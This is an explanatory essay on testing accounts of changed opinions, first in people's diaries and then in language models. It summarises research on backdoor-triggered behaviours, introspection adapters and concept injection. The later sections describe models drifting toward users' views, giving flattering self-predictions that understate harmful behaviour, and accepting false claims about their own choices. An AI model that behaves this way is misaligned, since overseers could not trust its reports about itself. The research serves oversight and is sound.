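The absence of diary entries about a subject is stronger evidence if the person would have written about it often. Suppose a man says that he had doubts about his job throughout 2018, but his diary for that year doesn't mention any. If someone with such doubts had a 10% chance of writing about them each month, and the months were independent, there would be a 28% chance (0.9 to the power of 12) of no entries about them all year, so their absence is only weak evidence against his account. If the chance were 30% a month, a year without any would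 happen only about 1% of the time, and he should probably trust the diary over his memory.

Even a carefully kept diary can have gaps. The blogger esharpe1 (2026) has kept a journal since June 2016 and follows good rules, such as never editing an old entry and never avoiding a difficult topic, but the journal has no entries from 2019. Someone with such a gap can compare 2018 with 2020 but can't say in which month a view changed. The missing year also makes several people in the journal appear to vanish and return.

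Average entry length has also fallen every year since 2018. A long entry has more room for second thoughts than a short one, so counting second thoughts per entry would make almost anyone whose entries get shorter look more decisive over time. Counting them per thousand words helps, but not if the short entries are mostly about travel plans. Words can also change their meaning for the writer, much like a response shift on a rating scale.

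### Measuring the complexity of reasoning

Some people claim to have changed not in what they think but in how well they reason: "I used to see everything in black and white." Researchers who want to test a claim like this can score old texts for integrative complexity, which measures how far a writer recognizes different perspectives on an issue and connects them. The usual scale runs from 1 to 7. These invented sentences show roughly what the lower, middle and higher scores mean:

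| Score | Example |
|---|---|
| 1 (one perspective) | "Rent control hurts tenants." |
| 3 (several perspectives, not connected) | "It protects people who already have a flat, but it puts builders off." |
| 5 (perspectives connected) | "How much the one matters against the other depends on how easily the city can build, so a limit that helps in the first year may hurt by the tenth." |

The score measures the structure of an argument, not whether it is correct, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning. An elaborate conspiracy theory can score higher than a short, true statement. A writer who has spent a month thinking a question through may write down only her conclusion, which would score 1.

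The kind of writing also affects complexity scores. A description of a walk seldom needs two perspectives, so a diarist who starts to record more walks will seem to think less deeply. esharpe1 makes this point, calling the measure imperfect for narration but effective for reasoning. The blogger had noticed that their sentences grew longer at college and wondered whether their thinking had become more complex or they had just learned to fill pages. Their complexity scores peaked at college, but longer passages leave more room for a second perspective, so the peak doesn't settle the question. Some entries also scored below 1, which isn't possible on the usual scale, so the scores can't be compared directly with published ones.

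A fairer test would use passages of similar length in which the writer argues about the same subject. Trained raters would score them without seeing the dates, though the scores would still measure only what she wrote down.

### Language models as readers

Reading ten years of diaries takes weeks, so people have begun to give the job to language models. In one common method, called retrieval, a program cuts the archive into chunks, finds the ones that seem closest in meaning to the question, and passes only those to the model. If the woman used to write about "greedy landlords" and never used the words "rent control", the program may miss those entries. The model can then wrongly report that she had no opinion before 2016.

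esharpe1 first tried this with a model running on their own computer, and found that it retrieved passages crudely and misread statements. They got further after removing sensitive material and building their own system around Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model.

Sethi's *I used a local LLM to analyze my journal entries* describes the errors in more detail. Sethi had written 162 entries in 2025, almost 194,000 words, and didn't want to send them to a company, so the models had to fit on a laptop. Those models could handle only one entry at a time. They repeatedly reported that Sethi had "dinner with Sarah" that year, but Sethi doesn't know a Sarah, and the name came from an example in the instructions. When asked to list people Sethi had met for the first time, the models produced nonsense, because a single entry didn't show who was new. When they were given a running list of terms from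 earlier entries to keep the wording consistent, they made up stranger things.

These were small models, compressed to fit on the machine, and larger ones probably make fewer such mistakes. But Sethi thinks the bigger problem was the failure to decide beforehand what questions to ask, which a better model wouldn't have fixed.

Running a language model on one's own computer protects privacy, but the model can still draw on its training to suggest connections between a person's notes that the person never made. Quah (2026), in *AI inversion*, used a local model to look for connections in four years of notes, papers and talks, and reasoned that because everything ran locally, any conclusion "comes only from thoughts I had myself". Some of those conclusions could instead have come from the model's training. Anyone asking how their thinking developed needs to keep such suggestions out of the evidence.

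The simplest safeguard is to have the model return exact quotations with dates, then use an ordinary search program to look for each one in the archive. This catches invented passages and wrong dates, but not genuine passages that the model has misinterpreted. The reader also has to check the surrounding paragraph, in case the diarist was being sarcastic or copying out someone else's opinion.

Someone has to read a random sample of entries by hand to estimate how many relevant passages the model missed, because checking its quotations covers only the passages it found. Suppose the reader finds 20 relevant passages in the sample, and the model had found 15 of them, or 75%. If the model found 81 genuine passages in the whole archive, there are probably about 108 (81 / 0.75), and it missed around 27. With only 20 passages in the sample, the true share that the model found could easily be anywhere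 from 53% to 89%.

She should also work out the rate separately for different years. If the model found nine of ten recent passages but only six of ten early ones, perhaps because her vocabulary had changed, her interest in housing would seem to have grown more than it did.

A model that scores passages shouldn't see the account it is testing, for the same reason as a human scorer. Hiding the dates from it may be harder. esharpe1 had a model write imitation entries and hid them one at a time among real ones, in batches of 3 to 12, and Claude picked out the fake with great confidence and very few errors. A model that sensitive to style might also tell a college entry from a recent one without a date. Having it rewrite the passages in a uniform style before scoring would hide the stylistic clues, but could also change the opinions.

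esharpe1 had some expectations about how their writing had changed. For instance, they expected the variety of their vocabulary to level off after college, but it kept rising. However, they didn't first write down how they thought they had changed and then check each claim against the entries. An archive this large, with its entries left unedited, would be well suited to that test.

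## Language models' reports of how training changed them

Researchers can often put new questions to a language model as it was before a change, because that version is still saved as a file. This isn't possible with people, whose past thoughts can be checked only against records made at the time, such as diaries.

Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that a language model uses to compute its output. Developers can change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples, such as conversations with customers. Fine-tuning either adjusts the original weights or leaves them unchanged and adds a small set of extra ones, called an adapter, which developers can attach and remove. Either way, anyone who has both versions of the model can ask them the same questions on the same day, enough times to average out random variation in the answers.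 The answers from before fine-tuning give the earlier position (E) and those from after it give the current position (C), so C − E is the change that fine-tuning made.

The earlier version also shows how the model would answer without the training, information that no survey or diary could provide. It doesn't show which training examples mattered.

A model may have less evidence than a person about how it has changed. Someone who has lost her faith may remember particular arguments, or her last visit to church. Fine-tuning alters a model's weights but may leave it with no memory of the training or of its earlier version. The model can still give a convincing answer when a user asks how it has changed, because it has learned from human writing how self-descriptions sound. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that training data include demonstrations of introspection,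 and that models may make up claims about their mental states.

### When a self-report counts as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose that a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. A report can therefore be accurate without being introspective. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model more cautious, and the model describes itself as cautious because most writing about AI assistants describes them that way. It would have given the same description before the fine-tuning, so the description is accurate, but the change didn't cause it.

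Comșa and Shanahan illustrate the requirement with two examples from Google's Gemini models. In the first, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini had no way of doing. They conclude that the description imitates what human writers say about their work.

The second example concerns temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more or less random. With the temperature set low, Gemini noted that its responses had been consistent and estimated that the setting was low. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection, because the setting had shaped the text from which Gemini drew its conclusion. (With the temperature set high, the same question produced a wrong answer.)

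However, anyone else who read the text could have drawn the same conclusion. Siyuan Song and colleagues objected in 2025 that introspection requires privileged access to oneself, not merely a causal link. Nisbett and Wilson had applied a similar test to people by comparing participants' explanations with observers' guesses. Besides being accurate, a model's report of a change therefore needs to be caused by that change and to be more accurate than a report from an outsider with the same information.

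### Naming a trained habit

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models can name habits they gained from fine-tuning. According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), Betley's team trained models on examples of behaviour, such as risky choices, without describing the behaviour in words. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking with significant accuracy, even though nothing in the conversation hinted at it.

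Plunkett and colleagues asked for more exact reports. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on choices made by 100 characters. Each character chose between things of one kind. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats. A random number from −100 to 100 set how strongly a character liked or disliked each of five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them. The training data included 50 choices by each character but not the numbers.

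The researchers inferred the models' learned preferences from new choices, much as the study of people choosing homes had done (the psychologist Adam Morris worked on both). They asked the models in separate sessions to state how heavily they weighed each attribute, so the models couldn't have worked out their preferences by looking back at their choices. The stated preferences correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. The correlations were 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models, which had not seen the characters' choices, so common sense can't explain the result.

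Next, the researchers trained the models to give correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the 0.80 for the people choosing homes. Correlations also rose for new characters whose tastes the models had to assume, such as Jean Valjean's taste in cereal, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the smaller model. This result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, since an outsider could assume much the same about Jean Valjean.

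Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on a character's choices may have created a separate tendency to give matching descriptions, with no link between the process that makes the choices and the one that produces the reports. For example, text by people who take risks probably contains more sentences like "I'm a risk-taker", so training a model to make risky choices could also make it more likely to describe itself that way.

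These experiments also tested only whether models could report their current position. A model that correctly reports Macbeth's dislike of high ceilings hasn't shown that it can tell whether the dislike is new.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

Researchers can also train a model to answer questions about how it has changed. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their method Diff Interpretation Tuning. In its simplest form it works like this:

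1. Choose a topic, say Harry Potter, as the correct answer.
2. Have a language model write replies in the manner of a Harry Potter fan, and fine-tune a copy of the original model on them.
3. Repeat this with thousands of other topics, so that each copy's change in weights has a known label.
4. Train a single adapter that makes any of these copies answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" correctly.
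5. Attach the adapter to copies with topics it has never met, and compare their answers with the labels.

In the main test, each copy had a hidden habit. One behaved like an ordinary assistant unless the user's message began with a code starting with 432, in which case it referred to American basketball. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 such copies and tested it on another 100. A language model scored the copies' answers from 1 to 5 for how close they were to the true topic. Copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. Another language model, which tried to guess the topic from the copy's replies to 20 ordinary questions, scored 1.38.

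A second adapter was tested on news. Each copy of the language model had been trained on 100 stories based on one headline, but never on the headline itself, and the adapter had to make the copy produce that headline. The average score was 4.22.

Neither adapter worked on the other's copies, where the news adapter scored 1.22 and the topic adapter 1.25. Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, and it failed on all 100 test copies of each of the five models they tried. They suggest that a trigger may be harder to recover than the behaviour it sets off, because a network can recognize a code without containing it in a form the network can output. Like the students who said "Tide" and never mentioned the word pairs, the copies could report the behaviour but not what triggered it.

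*Introspection Adapters* (2026) takes the same approach with a wider range of planted behaviours, including models that answer maths questions correctly only if the user gives a password. It also trains the adapter to prefer the true description of a model to descriptions of unrelated behaviours.

### Introspection or a trained reader

The adapters meet the causal requirement. Every test copy received the same question and adapter. The copies differed only in how fine-tuning had changed them, so those changes must explain why their correct answers differed.

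It is less clear that the copies are introspecting. They could report almost nothing without the adapter, which learned from thousands of other copies that the researchers had labelled. Similarly, a doctor who has learned from thousands of labelled scans can read a new patient's scan without making the patient more self-aware. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter reads the changed weights or the activity those weights produce as the model runs. Reading the activity would be closer to what people usually mean by introspection, because the information would come from the process that drives the behaviour.

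In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) trained a complete copy of Qwen3-14B, the reader, to describe changes that fine-tuning had made to other copies. For each description, they temporarily added the change to the reader's weights and asked it an open question that gave no hint of the subject, such as what knowledge it had just gained. They sometimes added no change, or random noise, and trained the reader to answer in those cases that it had learned nothing. In their view, earlier methods readily produced made-up descriptions of changes that carried no information.

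On changes the reader had never seen, it scored only 16% for new behaviours and 2% for new facts when allowed up to 100 attempts. The usual definition of this score counts one correct description in 100 attempts as a success, but a user who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which attempt to trust. The changes did contain some information that could be read, since the true description was about 13% more probable per token (a word or part of a word) when Chen and colleagues had added the matching change than when they had added another change of the same kind.

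The topic adapter had to answer one question about one kind of change, while the separate reader could encounter any of thousands of facts and behaviours, so these figures don't show that a separate reader works worse than a self-describing copy. Separate readers show that a description can depend on a change in weights without being a self-report.

### Side effects that nobody planned

In the studies described so far, the researchers planted the change and knew the right answer. But developers usually want to know about changes they didn't intend. For example, fine-tuning a model on harmless customer conversations may make it more willing to help with fraud.

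In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (August 2026), Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues studied side effects of fine-tuning. They downloaded 213 adapters that other people had made for two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, mostly for purposes other than testing safety. Each model responded to 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud, with and without each adapter. A language model rated how fully each response complied, from 1 to 5.

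If a model averaged 1.8 on cyberattacks before fine-tuning and 2.6 after, the change would be +0.8, and the correct report would be that the model had become riskier. The researchers turned these differences into five labels, from "substantially safer" to "substantially riskier". To score longer reports, they gave another language model the answers from before and after fine-tuning and had it write ten descriptions of what had changed for each model and category. Reports that matched what these descriptions had in common scored best.

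The table shows how often each method got the direction right (safer, unchanged or riskier) for fine-tuned models that were not used in the training.

| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model | 12.9% | 29.4% | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Guessing at random | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
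| Always giving the commonest answer | 64.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Simple classifier | 66.4% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Standard adapter | 71.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| New adapter | 72.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

Asking the fine-tuned model directly did worse than guessing in all four columns. The most common correct answer must have been "unchanged", because always giving the most common answer scores the same with three labels as with five. In the first column, that answer was correct 64.6% of the time and the models were correct only 12.9% of the time, so they recognized at most a fifth of the cases in which little had changed. In the other unchanged cases, they either reported a change that hadn't happened or gave an answer that fit none of the labels.

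The adapters did much better than that, but the new one was only slightly more accurate than a method that ignores the model and always answers "unchanged". That method never detects a change, so its accuracy overstates how well it works. On a score that gives the three answers equal weight, it got 26.2 in the first column, while the new adapter got 57.9. In the last column the scores were much closer, at 22.5 for the method and 26.3 for the adapter. All these figures are uncertain because Yoshida and colleagues set aside only about a tenth of the 213 models for this test.

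The simple classifier received the model's internal activity as a list of numbers and learned which patterns went with which label. It did about as well as the standard adapter, and it beat the new adapter in the first column on the score that weights the answers equally, with 61.4. So it isn't clear that the adapters get anything out of the model that an outside measuring device couldn't. They do add an account in ordinary language, and those accounts scored higher in every comparison than the ones from models without an adapter.

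The researchers also tested whether the changes made by fine-tuning caused the models' answers about them. They took ten pairs of fine-tuned models in which one had become safer and the other riskier. While one model answered, they replaced the internal activity due to its fine-tuning with the other's. With the new adapter, which processes that activity separately, the answer tended to shift towards the one that was right for the other model. The shift was weaker with the standard adapter and sometimes went in the opposite direction, so that adapter's correct answers may depend less on the change they describe.

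### Predicting one's own behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) gives the strongest evidence that models' ordinary self-descriptions aren't about the particular model giving them. Blandfort and Pawar tested 12 models and settings, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on nine kinds of behaviour, among them bias, lying under pressure and giving in to users. To test giving in, they measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when a user objected, in each of many school and university subjects, and then asked the model to estimate those rates. Most of the study concerns current behaviour rather than change, but a model that can't describe its current behaviour is unlikely to describe correctly how it has changed.

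The figures below are average correlations between predicted and measured rates.

| Who predicts, and about what | Information given | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its own past behaviour | 0.19 |
| An outside analyst, about the model | The same past behaviour | 0.28 |
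| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Nobody (average behaviour of the other models) | None from the model itself | 0.53 |

Models' self-reports were almost useless when based on a description alone. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, predicted that it would give in to users 0% of the time in every subject. Giving the models some of their own measured results helped, but Claude Sonnet 4 predicted their behavior more accurately from the same results, with an advantage of about 0.10 (margin of error from 0.02 to 0.19). Sonnet 4 may have been a better forecaster than the smaller models in the test, but that can't fully explain the findings, because the models also predicted no better from their own results than from another model's.

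The observer was more accurate than the models, whereas in the study of people choosing homes, participants were more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices. Models' answers about themselves also predicted other models' behaviour almost as well as their own (0.25 against 0.27), which suggests that they were describing AI assistants in general. Their descriptions were also flattering. For six harmful kinds of behaviour, models predicted rates for themselves that were on average 15 percentage points lower than the rates they predicted for a generic AI agent.

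A correlation across conditions is a demanding test, because a model might correctly report that it gives in too easily without being able to tell whether it does so more on history than on chemistry. The finding therefore doesn't contradict the result for Betley's risk-seeking models, which only had to name one broad habit. Some of the tests also left a model little to know about itself in particular. On one test of ability, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to each model. The share was about 97% on some tests of agents following rules, but self-reports predicted almost nothing on those tests either.

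Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, to see whether training could give them the self-knowledge they lacked. The models learned to predict what was in the records, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. People tend to make the opposite mistake, remembering an old belief as closer to their new one than it was.

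The earlier study *Looking Inward* (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion. After training, models predicted features of their own answers better than other models trained on the same data did, and when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. To reconcile the two results, Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can work out its answer to a single question internally and report on it, but that the rate at which it gives in across hundreds of conversations isn't present in any one computation. If that is right, questions about how training changed a model's general habits are among the hardest for it to answer, because they depend on two such rates, one before training and one after.

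### Looking for a shared cause inside the model

A self-report can be right by luck or from general knowledge, so it would help to be able to check where it came from. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) call a report faithful if it matches the model's behaviour, and grounded if the process that drives the behaviour also produces the report. They reserve "introspection" for reports that are both, which is close to Comșa and Shanahan's requirement.

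They trained Qwen3 models on random preferences of the kind that Plunkett had used, and never on reports of those preferences. The largest model, with 32 billion weights, learned to choose well long before it could say how it chose:

| | After 1,000 training steps | After 3,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Choices match the intended preferences | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Reports match the choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

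The smaller models learned to choose about as well, but their self-reports didn't become accurate. Self-reports from one version of a model are therefore a poor guide to what other versions could report, even when the versions behave alike.

A language model processes text through a series of layers. Atkinson and colleagues removed parts of the added weights layer by layer, and found that the later, accurate version held its preferences five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate one. They suspect that information has to enter the network early enough for the parts that produce words to use it. A second experiment supports this idea. A model with 14 billion weights that couldn't report its preferences after ordinary training became much better at reporting them when the researchers allowed only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers to change.

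One proposed test compares the added weights that matter most when the model chooses with those that matter most when it reports. A similarity of 1 would mean the two tasks rely on the same weights in the same proportions, and 0 would mean no overlap. In 32 pairs of models, each trained on a single new character, the average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Researchers can make this comparison without reading the report.

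The researchers also kept only the weights that mattered most for one task and checked how much of the model's performance on the other task remained. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer weight matrices than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect. This is better evidence of a common cause than similarity alone, because it comes from intervening on the model.

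The test isn't yet reliable enough to judge a single model. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves with the reported averages and spreads, a cut-off at 0.2 would reject about 30% of the accurate reporters and accept about 12% of the inaccurate ones. An accurate reporter with a low score might also be right for the wrong reasons, which Atkinson and colleagues call a correct confabulator. All the accurate reporters in this comparison were built on the version trained for 3,000 steps and all the inaccurate ones on the version trained for 1,000, so the longer training itself could explain some of the difference in scores.

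### When training text changes the description and the behaviour

Developers often give a model a character by training it on examples of how that character talks. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that this can change more than how the model talks. They wrote short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone with one of six beliefs about themselves: that they were worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. Hardly any of the reactions named the belief.

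The researchers trained ten open models on one belief at a time, then showed them everyday situations with six possible replies and recorded which reply each model rated most probable. Some questions were of kinds the training hadn't covered, such as how the model explains events or copes with them. On these, the models picked the reply that matched the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, compared with one time in six before training.

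Their behaviour on unrelated tasks changed too. Models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable were about three to six times as likely as models trained on the opposite belief to answer "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer correctly. Both groups were trained, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the first losing confidence and how much from the second gaining it.

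Such a model might well describe itself as unsure, and its behaviour would match. But the match wouldn't show that the description came from the behaviour, because the same training text could have produced both. Plunkett and colleagues couldn't rule out this possibility for Macbeth's ceilings. Something similar happened to the Swedish students who defended political answers they had never given and later moved towards them.

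When Wu and colleagues presented the same reactions as the thoughts of a man named Sam, three of the models still shifted by about 15 to 17 percentage points, compared with 19 to 22 when the reactions were the models' own replies. Their judgements about other people also changed by about as much as their judgements about themselves, so a developer who asked such a model only about itself would miss part of what the training had changed.

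## Language models' reports of changes during use

A language model's answers can also change without further training. After a long argument with a user, a model may defend a view that it rejected at the start. Its weights are the same, but its context has changed. The context is the text the model works from, including the conversation so far and any documents that someone has added. A model asked whether it has changed its mind can often reread its earlier answer, in which case a correct reply shows only that it can read the conversation.

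Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity directly while it runs. The text contains no sign of the change, at least until the model starts to reply, so the model can't report it correctly by rereading the text.

### How far a conversation moves a model's answers

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same question before and after a task. For questions about moral dilemmas and risky requests, the model spent ten rounds talking with another model that debated it or tried to persuade it. For questions about politics, such as gun control or abortion, it read up to 80,000 words of political writing or researched a topic online.

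Each question offered two opposing statements, and the researchers counted how often the model switched from one to the other. They also gave the model tasks in which an action implied an opinion (for example, choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism) and counted how often its actions switched.

| Model and activity | Stated opinions that switched | Actions that switched |
|---|---|---|
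| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5, persuasion with facts | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Grok 4, online research | 10.8% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5, online research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

A model would switch some answers even if it just answered the same questions twice in a row. But GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its political opinions after online research, so random variation must be small, at least on those questions.

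Geng and colleagues write in their abstract that models' actions changed in line with their stated opinions, but their detailed results show only a partial match. In debates, GPT-5 changed its opinions more than its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4 did the reverse. A model could therefore report correctly that its stated opinion had not changed and still act differently than before.

A model might also be wrong about what changed its answers. For one test, the researchers used three conservative works and ten political questions, and Grok 4 switched sides about 90% of the time. It switched just as often after they had blanked out the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each question. If someone had asked Grok 4 what persuaded it, it might well have named an argument about gun control that it would have switched without. (DeepSeek-V3.1 switched less often with the sentences blanked out, but the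 difference came to only about three answers.)

A model may also switch its answer as a concession to the user. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a judge model scored the position that other models took at each of five turns. The position was the same at the end as at the start in only 31.5% of 289 conversations, and models typically began with a balanced answer and drifted towards the user's side. If a model that had given in this way said its view hadn't changed, its first and last answers would suggest that the report was wrong, but they can't show whether the model changed its view or only what it was willing to say.

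### Whether models can tell that their answers moved

Geng and colleagues compared models' answers but didn't ask the models whether they had changed. A limited search found no study that checked such reports against measured shifts, with or without the transcript.

Some studies come close to testing whether language models accurately report changes in their own thinking during use. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), researchers told a model to play the author of a post on an online forum and asked whether a reply had changed "your view". This tests whether the model can judge how persuasive the reply would be to that author, not whether it can report a change in its own opinion.

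In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested 15 models for choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped. Each model chose the better of two AI responses and gave its reasons. The experimenter then calmly said that the model had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. People did far worse at a similar task, noticing only 9% of the swaps, but unlike the models, they couldn't look back at their original choice.

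Even the models that accepted the false statement could have corrected it, because their choice was still in the transcript. When Wu removed the models' reasons and left only the choice, acceptance of the false statement rose significantly in four of the 15 models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu concludes that some models had only been comparing the false statement with their own earlier words. Models also usually changed their choice when a user described it correctly but pushed them to change it (a median of 91.4% of the time across 13 models).

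Deleting the whole transcript wouldn't make a better test, because the model would have no earlier choice to remember. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told a model to choose secretly from ten numbered options. Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a choice of its own. If the model later names option 7, it isn't recalling an earlier choice. When the researchers wrote a secret choice into the context, the model assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%.

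An ordinary chat model's changed opinion depends on the text in the same way. If researchers delete the text, the model goes back to its original opinion and has no change left to report. They can, however, keep the text that changed the opinion and leave out the earlier answer:

1. Ask fresh copies of the model to rate a statement from 0 to 100. Their average is the earlier position (E).
2. Have other copies read the book or go through the debate, then ask them for the rating. This gives the current position (C).
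3. Ask a third set of copies, which have the same text in their context, what they would have answered without it. This gives the recalled position (R).
4. Give the text to a different model and have it estimate the first model's answers.
5. Repeat the third step with the earlier answer left in the transcript, to see how much rereading helps.

Suppose that E is 30, C is 60 and R is 55. The recall shift is (55 − 30) / (60 − 30), or 0.83, so the model would report only 5 points of its 30-point change. If the other model estimated the earlier rating at 45, it would be more accurate than the model that changed, with an error of 15 points instead of 25.

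### Injecting a concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested whether models can report a change that isn't in the text at all. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, he describes a method called concept injection:

1. Record the model's internal activity in response to a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activity for the same request about other words. What remains is a pattern associated with bread.
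2. Tell the model that researchers may inject a thought into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
3. Add the pattern to the model's activity while it processes the question and replies. On control trials, add nothing.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the injected concept, and then identified the concept correctly. Without that rule, a model could write "bread", notice that the word was out of place in its reply, and infer that the concept had been injected.

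Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best of the models tested. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the layer and strength of injection that worked best. None of the released Claude models reported an injection in 100 control trials. The injected patterns also didn't raise Opus 4.1's rate of "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so they didn't simply make it more inclined to say yes.

Some failed replies still reflected the injected concept. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model's reply was that it had detected nothing and that the ocean was calm. The wording of the question also affected the results. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, the injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 replies contained a hint of the right concept.

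Another of Lindsey's experiments works like choice blindness. He inserted an unrelated word, "bread", into the conversation as if Opus 4.1 had said it. When he asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But when he also added the activity pattern for "bread" to the model's activity from before that reply, it accepted the word as intended. The model apparently relied on its earlier activity as well as the transcript, so altering that activity could make it misreport its own intentions.

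### Later tests of concept injection

Researchers have since found similar effects in models that anyone can download. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, Gemma 3 27B detected injections 38.2% of the time on average, with no false alarms. Of the 500 concepts, the model detected 55 at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. The absence of false alarms depended on the prompt, which numbered each trial from 1 to 10. When the researchers changed the number to 30, the model reliably and falsely reported detecting apples.

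*Latent Introspection* (2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to testing whether a model can report a past change. The researchers injected a concept into a Qwen model with 32 billion weights during the first turn of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking the model about it. The model's internal activity showed signs that it had detected the injection, even when its written answer denied this.

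Models can also detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), Gemma 3 27B detected and named 34.7% of injected concepts, with three false alarms in 972 trials. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, reported 61% of injected concepts but named only 3.3%. It reported 9% of random patterns and gave no false alarms.

Critics have suggested that a model may say "yes" in response to anything unusual. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, cites work by Shashwat Singh and colleagues in which models could not reliably tell an intervention on their internal states from a manipulation of their input. A model that reacts to anything unusual doesn't need to know what its activity was like before, so its report would be closer to "something is odd now" than to an account of how it has changed.

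### Real changes and sham ones

Ferrara looked for a similar ability in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights and didn't find it. He gave each model questions from standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, altered part of its internal activity, for instance by scaling it up or down, and asked whether its computation had changed. On sham trials he altered nothing but still asked whether the computation had changed.

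Sham trials are necessary because some models almost always give the same answer. Mistral-7B reported a change on 95% of real trials, which would be impressive if it hadn't also reported one on almost 90% of sham trials. Psychologists use a measure called d′ (d-prime) to separate the ability to detect something from the habit of saying yes:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of real trials on which the model reports a change, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sham trials on which it does. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

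| Reports a change on real trials | Reports a change on sham trials | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.25 − (−0.25) = 0.5 |
| 20% | 0.5% | −0.84 − (−2.58) = 1.7 |

The last row is roughly Opus 4.1's result. Because z(0%) is infinite, the calculation uses half a false alarm in 100 trials instead of zero. The model missed most injections, but its d′ is high because it gave no false alarms.

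Ferrara tested Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on 11,216 pairs of real and sham trials and found a d′ of 0.004 when unusable answers were dropped. Counting those answers as reports of no change moves d′ to −0.12. Neither figure is evidence that the models detected anything.

There is less evidence on the other six models. A smaller test of all eight produced only 508 usable pairs, ten of them from the smallest model, and an overall d′ of 0.00. Scores from so few pairs are unreliable. For example, Mistral scored 0.37 on 74 pairs in this test but 0.02 on 3,646 pairs in the larger one.

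A simple classifier reading the models' internal activity could tell real trials from sham ones with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B, so the activity did contain the information. After Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to report this kind of change, it answered correctly on all 200 test trials. As with the adapters that report the effects of fine-tuning, models may need training before they use such information in their answers.

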